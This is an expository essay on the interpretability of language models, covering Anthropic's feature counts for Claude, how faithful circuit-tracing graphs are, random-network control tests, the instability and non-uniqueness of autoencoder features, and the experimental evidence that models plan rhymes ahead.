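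### Thirty million out of a billion

Templeton and colleagues declined to estimate the total number of features. Amodei supplied a rough figure a year later, writing that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He called the result a small fraction and left the division to his readers:

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 3\%$$

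The real share is probably lower than 3%. The 30 million features include dead ones, and counting only the 12 million live ones reduces the share to 1.2%. Amodei's estimate of a billion "or more" concepts was for a small model, and Claude 3 Sonnet was medium-sized, so its total could be much higher. With ten billion concepts, the share would be 0.12%. Amodei also presented the estimate as Anthropic's belief, not as a measurement. Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short", even in the one layer they studied. A shortfall of two orders of magnitude would put the share at 1%.

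A list can explain 65% of the variance and contain 3% of the concepts because a few concepts are very common and most are very rare. Templeton and colleagues suggest, tentatively, a link with Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent, and so on. Suppose that a model has a billion concepts that follow this law exactly, and that researchers have found the 12 million most common. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* is close to ln *N* + 0.58, so the share of all occurrences that their list covers is

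$$\frac{\ln(12{,}000{,}000) + 0.58}{\ln(1{,}000{,}000{,}000) + 0.58} \approx 0.79.$$

In this idealised model, 1.2% of the concepts account for 79% of the occurrences. Occurrences are not the same as variance, and real concepts won't follow the law exactly. But the calculation shows how a list can cover most of what comes up in ordinary text and still omit nearly all of the language model's concepts.

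A deeper problem with the estimate is that nobody has defined what counts as one feature. When the San Francisco feature splits into eleven, the count rises by ten, although the researchers had already found a feature for San Francisco. The longer lists also contain earthquake features with no counterpart in the shortest list, and these raise the count in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became more specific as the list of features got longer. Someone counting concepts here could count one, for saying "during", or one for each context in which the model uses the word. Longer lists can also make general features miss some cases. For example, a feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los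 Angeles because more specific features cover them. The 3% therefore depends on both how finely the researchers chose to divide the model and how much of it they found.

### How closely the replacement matches the original

In the abstract of a 2026 edition of their paper, Templeton and colleagues say they "lack rigorous methods" for checking whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes. Circuit tracing lets researchers measure part of this by running the replacement model and comparing it with the original.

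Ameisen and colleagues report that the two models' top choice of next token matched in about 50% of cases. That figure comes from a small 18-layer research model, not from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered the figure, but excluding the original's mistakes may have raised it. The test is demanding because a small error in an early layer can disrupt every later layer.

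The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million. The method fitted Claude 3.5 Haiku less well, even with three times as many features.

In a map of the model's computation on a single prompt, error nodes represent the part that the features do not explain. An error node influences later features but has no inputs of its own, so researchers cannot trace an answer back past it. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter". In one of their examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling of the request, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

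Ameisen and colleagues score each graph in two ways. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths to the answer that start at the prompt rather than at an error node. Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from known sources. Its completeness is 80%, but the share that researchers can trace through all three steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. One example graph from the research model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

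Those scores are for the graph before pruning. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show how much is lost with different amounts of pruning.

| Points kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate coverage figures for the simplified diagrams that most readers see, because these leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that represent the fact that a prompt is about arithmetic.

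The scores also don't show whether the original model uses the same steps. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted. The rankings of measured effects and predicted influence had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made matching changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, and the errors in the size of the effects were worse for longer lists of features, even though longer lists gave better coverage.

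None of these scores covers attention, because the graphs take the original model's attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

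### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call the share hard to quantify precisely. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. The estimate can't be applied to everything people ask Claude, because the prompts were not a random sample of real use. Ameisen and colleagues also chose their cases selectively, focusing their paper on those where attention is not the crux, which is where the method works best.

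The published examples were also selected. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Such examples can't show how often the model uses the mechanisms they illustrate. For instance, the researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they investigated. Anthropic's public article included the warning about a fraction of the computation but left out the success rate. It did describe the findings it presented as some of the "most striking", which hints at the selection.

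The work was also slow. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Each graph explains one output token. An answer of 1,000 words has roughly 1,300 tokens, so at an hour per graph, a full analysis would take one person about eight months. Not every token needs a graph, but current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

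### Work since March 2025

Researchers have since worked on most of these gaps. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to include the results in attribution graphs. The "Aunt Sally" text requires this type of explanation, linking the final "Aunt" to the earlier "Aunt" before "Sally". But in February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token", and proposed their own method.

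Automation has reduced the hours of human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a less laborious way to group a graph's features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole description of a graph. Their program records what activates each feature and what the feature affects, groups features with similar profiles, and has a language model write and score a description of each group. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks already analysed by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, it also found groups of features behind a trick that gets the model to give harmful advice. The March 2025 figure of hours per prompt is therefore out of date, but faster labelling doesn't fill the gaps in a graph or make its error nodes easier to interpret.

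*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes tests on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low made this more likely. In a language model, the equivalent would be a graph in which "Dallas" leads straight to "Austin" when the model had gone through "Texas". In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

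Ameisen and colleagues had seen a mild version of this in 2025. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. The average path was 3.7 steps long with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Shorter paths also raise the replacement score, because they have fewer places for an error node to interrupt them. The graph with a completeness of 0.80 had a replacement score of 0.61. With single-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Path length could account for nearly all of this gap, since raising each completeness to the power of its path length gives 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7). The calculation is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.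 If some of the short paths are false shortcuts, though, part of the higher replacement score comes from the transcoder getting the mechanism wrong.

Most work on newer models has had aims other than coverage. The open versions of circuit tracing that Neuronpedia describes support small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with two and four billion parameters. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praised Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, and a study like that can succeed without covering much of the model. Goodfire's 2026 neuron experiment measured how few activations the model needs, not how many anyone has understood. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce sentences, so there is no list of items to count and compare with a total.

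Anthropic's researchers still work on the older tool, the sparse autoencoder. *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new variety, with a request to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting. But the team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely, so replacing the 3% figure with a new one has become less of a goal. On the index page of its interpretability research, Anthropic says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally", which a reader might not guess from the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*.

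### Scale, borders and blank areas

The length of a feature list corresponds fairly well to the scale of a map, since a longer list shows San Francisco in more detail, as a street map does. But maps at different scales agree with one another, and a street map of San Francisco fits inside a map of California. Anthropic trained each list separately, and a general feature in a short list can split into narrower ones in a longer list, or miss some of the cases it covered before. Measuring a coastline is a better comparison, because a shorter ruler follows more of the small bays and gives a greater length. A count of features therefore means little without the length of the list, which plays the same role as the length of the ruler.

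The 2024 map covered only the middle layer of one version of one model. Templeton and colleagues built it from text, without images or the chat-formatted conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. In its public article, Anthropic mentioned the middle layer but not the missing conversations. Many of the features were still active in conversations and on pictures, so the map was useful beyond the kind of text used to build it, though nobody knows how far.

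The comparison with a map fails for blank areas. A mapmaker could leave the interior of Antarctica blank because latitude and longitude gave every unexplored place a position. Anthropic's diagrams of related features have no such grid. They arrange features by their distance from one another, so a London borough without a feature leaves no visible gap. Error nodes come closer to a map's blank areas, since they show where in a computation something is missing and how much it matters, but the simplified diagrams in public articles leave them out. The 2024 results are more like a gazetteer, the list of place names at the back of an atlas. They contain about 12 million working features, are most reliable for concepts people mention often, and don't show how many features are missing.

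## Control tests: what the methods report when there is nothing to find

A count of 12 million live features means more if the method would have found far fewer in a network that had learned nothing. A biologist who suspects that a speck is on the lens can look at an empty slide. Interpretability researchers can do a similar check by running the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. Anything the method appears to find there must come from the text, the architecture or the method itself.

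### Film reviews and an untrained BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running this test on BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, into a copy of BERT with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with the labels at a threshold that an unrelated component would pass by chance one time in twenty. As in the original salmon scan, the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect that it would remove these correlations.

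They also trained a linear probe on the untrained network's activations, and it predicted the labels of new sentences better than guessing would. This effect is real, so no correction removes it. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and traces of those lists survive the random layers. The probe can therefore use information already in the reviews to learn that sentences containing "dreadful" tend to be negative, even though the network has learned nothing.

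The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Suppose researchers run the same analysis on *B* random copies, and *b* of them score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual 5% threshold. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. BERT may well represent sentiment, and the gap between it and the random copies did widen in the later layers, but a probe that beats guessing is not evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

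Some findings hold up when trained models are compared with random copies. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. The researchers also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small open model called Pythia-160M. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts from for each token, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers clearly did better than the random ones. So training had added some geographic information beyond what the embeddings contained, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

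*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on luck, such as the choice of data, the random starting point or the number of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well |
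| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another |

The film-review analysis has two problems: its estimates contain error, and it shows only that a probe can recover sentiment, not that the network computes it. Standard statistics deals with the first problem, and comparison with random networks deals with much of the second. The paper therefore proposes that researchers compare every finding with a suitable random network and report how uncertain the finding is. The comparison often takes little compute, because researchers can randomise a single block of the network or rotate its activations at random without training anything.

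The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. The exemption covers much of the qualitative research that Olah and Jermyn defend, and it seems reasonable for a laboratory. It is harder to justify for a public article that presents the same observations as discoveries.

### Good labels for untrained features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. One had the weights from before training began. The other two had random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a stricter control, they also replaced every token's embedding in the trained model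 with fresh noise, so that a token never had the same embedding twice.

Heap and colleagues drew 100 features from each autoencoder and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a label for each feature. Llama then read passages with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature. A label scores well if most of these judgements are right.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did worse than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear gap in 2023, but in a single-layer model. The gap narrows as models grow, which is not reassuring, since commercial models are much larger than any of these.

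The features themselves were quite different, however. In an untrained network, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes. In a network with randomised weights, another was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Such features get good scores because a label for a single word is easy to apply, and even an untrained network represents different words with different numbers. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In later layers, the trained model's features responded to more varied tokens, while those of the random versions still responded to only one or a few.

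Some labels also made a feature sound grander than it was. One feature of a random network was most active on "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama labeled it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. A reader who saw only this label might think researchers had found a concept of power.

Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores cannot show that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is better than a label score, because the feature responds to both a photograph of the bridge and a Chinese sentence about it, and there is no reason to expect that in a network with random weights.

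### Successful edits with random directions

Interventions on the original model test more than labels do, at least when the comparison is with an untrained network. An untrained network writes gibberish whatever researchers do to its features, so no intervention could make it claim to be a bridge. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a complication in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the trained model, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

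In one version they froze every feature's direction at a random starting value, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use each direction. In another they froze the part that decides when a feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

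One of the tests edits facts by copying some feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still states that its people speak French. The ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73, while completely random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. The soft-frozen features also had labels almost as good as the ordinary ones, at 0.88 against 0.90.

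The soft-frozen result is less surprising than it looks. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This lets a soft-frozen direction move most of the way towards a useful concept. The scores for completely random directions are better evidence of a problem, because they are surprisingly high for directions that nobody had fitted to the model, though lower than the ordinary autoencoder's.

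The editing program has 73,728 features to choose from and learns which ones to copy. A set that large can contain a combination that works even if none of the features corresponds to anything the model uses. This criticism applies less to the experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who changed a single feature that they had already labeled based on the texts that activated it.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many autoencoders could recover. When some features were common and most were rare, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, similar to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real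 text, so these percentages don't apply to Claude. They do show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even when most of the features it lists are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Two good microscopes show the same cells on the same slide. Researchers can run a similar test on autoencoders, which start from random directions, by training two on the same activations and checking whether they learn the same features.

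Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two autoencoders that differed only in their starting values. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, both for the direction that activates the feature and for the direction the feature adds. The two runs shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per run, and 42% in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these had excellent labels, so a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

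Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They compared features only by the directions they add. About 52% were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features' labels also referred more often to fragments of words. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

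Gerasimov and colleagues then ran their own version of the dead salmon test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although automatic labels for the random network's features could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one in this test, where label scores might not have.

Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The type that penalises the sum of the feature strengths had under 1% unstable features and 76–81% stable ones, but its reconstruction was less accurate. Templeton and colleagues used this type to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is mildly encouraging. But their longest list had about two thousand times as many features as the lists in the GPT-2 experiment, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer lists overlap less.

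### Same region, different features

Unstable features still have some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions changed from run to run but stayed within much the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the full space.

A hiker can reach the same point by walking 3 kilometres east and 1 kilometre north from a car park, or by walking about 2.8 kilometres north-east and 1.4 kilometres south-east. The two routes share no direction. Similarly, two autoencoders can cover the same region of the activations but divide it along different directions.

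To check that this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features and confined 20 of them to a plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Researchers may therefore have good evidence that a model represents something in a certain region, but much weaker evidence that any one feature is a natural unit of that representation. The test doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

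### Changing the length of the list

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer list of features brings researchers closer to the true units. By "canonical" they mean a unique, complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features.

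Short lists of features are incomplete as well as coarse. One test moved features from a longer list into a shorter one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that reduced the error carried information that the shorter list lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-shortest list, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the shortest.

Longer lists create a different problem by merging concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A short list could have six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A longer list could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, so it favours the list of nine, even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

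Leask and colleagues looked for such merging in GPT-2 by training another autoencoder on the feature directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The microscope metaphor doesn't fit this merging, because a stronger lens doesn't join neighbouring cells together.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the length of the list of features to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. This is a sensible defense of the method, but a developer who adopts it can no longer suggest that the features were already in the model and a good enough microscope would reveal them.

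### Two circuits for one behaviour

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't work out what they are, however precisely you measure the total. Learning that their difference is 4 would tell you that they are 7 and 3. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence could single out one explanation.

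*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
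|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both small circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs, so one researcher could publish a diagram with A and another a diagram with B, and each could report perfect accuracy. Only the last two columns, where a single part is changed by intervention, show that both diagrams are incomplete. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple and each leaves out half of the mechanism.

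The choice of intervention also matters. If the input is 1 and a researcher switches off either A or B alone, the output stays at 1 because the other part still carries the signal. Someone who ran only these two experiments could conclude that neither part was involved.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could test that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could test separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and output 1 if either is true.

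Méloux and colleagues found many circuits within this network that reproduced its output perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. They tested every match by swapping in activations from other inputs and checking whether the algorithm and the network changed in the same way. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. So interventions can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

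It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. Researchers can test a network with two binary inputs on only four cases, which gives them few chances to catch a wrong explanation. They can test a language model on any number of prompts, but it has vastly more parts that could form rival circuits, and nobody can search every combination.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may need only an explanation that works. For example, a circuit that an engineer can use to correct a recurring error is useful even if another circuit would have worked as well. Uniqueness matters more when the engineer needs to know whether a danger is gone. If circuits A and B can each produce a harmful answer, the model can still produce it through B after the engineer finds and disables A. In such cases, *The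 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of only the one the method returned.

### From observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out six principles for getting from a result to a claim about a mechanism. Each can be put as a question:

| Question | How researchers can find out |
|---|---|
| How much of the result comes from the measurement? | Change the method, its settings or the network |
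| Is this the right kind of part to study? | Look at single neurons, features and larger groups |
| Does the model use the information? | Remove or change it and watch the later steps |
| What does the part do? | Test predictions on which rival accounts differ |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Intervene on several parts, separately and together |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the work on other training runs, tasks and models |

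It is easy to mistake information that is present in a brain or a network for information that the system uses. Scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across large parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. The probes on the untrained BERT are an extreme case, because they recovered sentiment from a network that had never learned to use it.

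Saying "Claude is thinking about the bridge" skips the same step. Researchers observed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active, but they would have to infer that the model was using the information. Amplifying the feature far beyond its normal range supports that inference only weakly.

The same questions apply to the better-known claims that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin and that it planned a rhyme in advance. For these claims, the researchers intervened on the intermediate steps, which is the right way to test whether a model uses them.

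Hu and colleagues cite some encouraging results on the last question in the table. In these studies, the algorithm a circuit carried out stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A public explanation that describes a general step in a computation may therefore hold up better than one that presents a particular feature as a discovery.

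## Experiments behind the claims that Claude plans and thinks

In its March 2025 article, Anthropic wrote that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". The evidence comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. The model's most likely answer was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

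A model could improvise this line, writing whatever follows sensibly and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could choose "rabbit" before it starts and write a line that ends there. The researchers expected improvisation, so they can't have found planning just because they hoped to.

### The rabbit, the habit and the colour green

When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through the attribution graph, they found an important group of features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

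The researchers then tested this account in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the line made sense and ended in "green", though it no longer rhymed. The same change at any other position in the text had no effect on the last word.

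The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They activated features for comparisons, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a", and so helped produce "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to produce a transition that suited "habit" instead.

The researchers tested whether this worked elsewhere by injecting "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A line about boxes of books was followed by "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", and in another poem a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". This is good evidence that the features are tied to the ending, because a general push towards the idea of green could put the word anywhere in the line. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature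 represents the animal as well as the word.

However, the 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, and is weak evidence of how often it forms one itself. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of their poems. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

The technical paper says that the model "displays signs of forward planning". The phrase "will plan" in the public sentence makes this sound like something Claude does every time it writes. The same sentence refers to "many words", which in the carrot couplet are the six before "rabbit". But the technical paper also calls the evidence "compelling" and states without hedging that the model plans backward.

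The same paper includes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan even one word. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked the model to put the letters together. The graph showed separate features promoting separate letters, and the model never combined them into a representation of the word. The researchers summarized the result by writing that the model "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it".

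### From changed probabilities to thoughts

The rhyme experiment can be described in increasingly ambitious ways, and each description needs more evidence than the one before.

| Description | Evidence it needs | What the 2025 study provides |
|---|---|---|
| Changing certain activations at the line break changes the probability of the last word | Interventions in the original model | Yes |
| Those activations represent "rabbit" | The same features are active on rabbits in unrelated texts | Yes, as far as feature labels can be trusted |
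| The model represents a possible ending before it starts the line, and this affects the ending | The features are active without any steering, and suppressing them changes the last word | Yes for the carrot couplet |
| The model writes the line so that the ending fits | Suppressing the features also changes earlier words, in a way that suits the new ending | Yes, in a few examples |
| The model chooses between endings | Several candidates are active, and weakening one favours another | Partly: "habit" replaced "rabbit" |
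| Claude plans its rhymes | A rate for ordinary poems, and a way to detect plans that the tool misses | No |
| Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words" | An agreed meaning of "thinks" | It depends on the meaning |

The last description, in which Claude "thinks of" words, is Anthropic's. The researchers have already shown this for the carrot couplet if "thinks of" only means that the model represents candidate words and that these affect the line. If it means that something in Claude deliberates over the words or is aware of them, their experiments don't test it, and repeating them on more couplets wouldn't test it either.

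### What counts as planning

Lindsey and colleagues name two signs of planning. The first is that the model considers several alternatives, and pushing it towards one changes what it does. The second is that it works backwards from a goal to choose its next words.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if it meets two testable conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

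Under this definition, reading a future word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on isn't planning, even though anyone who can inspect its memory can predict the numbers to come. Showing that the representation causes the later word isn't enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

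The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test of planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models and found that only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it was correct. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to randomly chosen features didn't help.

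The rhyme result can also be described in more modest terms. Hanna and Ameisen note that planning features seem to represent the word itself, whether or not the model is planning, so nothing marks "rabbit" as a goal. On this reading, the carrot and the rhyme activate the "rabbit" feature, which makes certain phrases more likely, and the line moves towards its ending without the model searching through possible ways to get there.

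This deflationary account fits the published results fairly well, but it is closer to an explanation of how a simple plan could work than to an alternative to planning. A person who thinks of a rhyme and then fills in the line may not search through many options either. The account does count against the idea that Claude drafts several lines and compares them, which nobody has observed.

### Rhymes in open models

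Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they don't have its weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model. Several groups have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The model answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for a feature that pointed to a future word and that, if removed early, would change the next token, change something in between and make the future word disappear. They found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had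 to grab". The model had improvised a good rhyme, so rhyming alone is not evidence of a plan.

The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it wrote code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" because Python counts from zero. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote an earlier comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Nainani and colleagues found that the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

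Maar and colleagues reached a much broader conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound and added a scaled version of the difference while the model read a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test whether the earlier words in the second line led towards the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model finish it. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

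Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when their Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. When they steered the rhyme features, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. Steering also changed the middle of the line, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the old words had. The models usually started the second line with little planning and took the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. A few features did seem to be involved in planning short phrases, such as a "night" feature that was active before "in the night".

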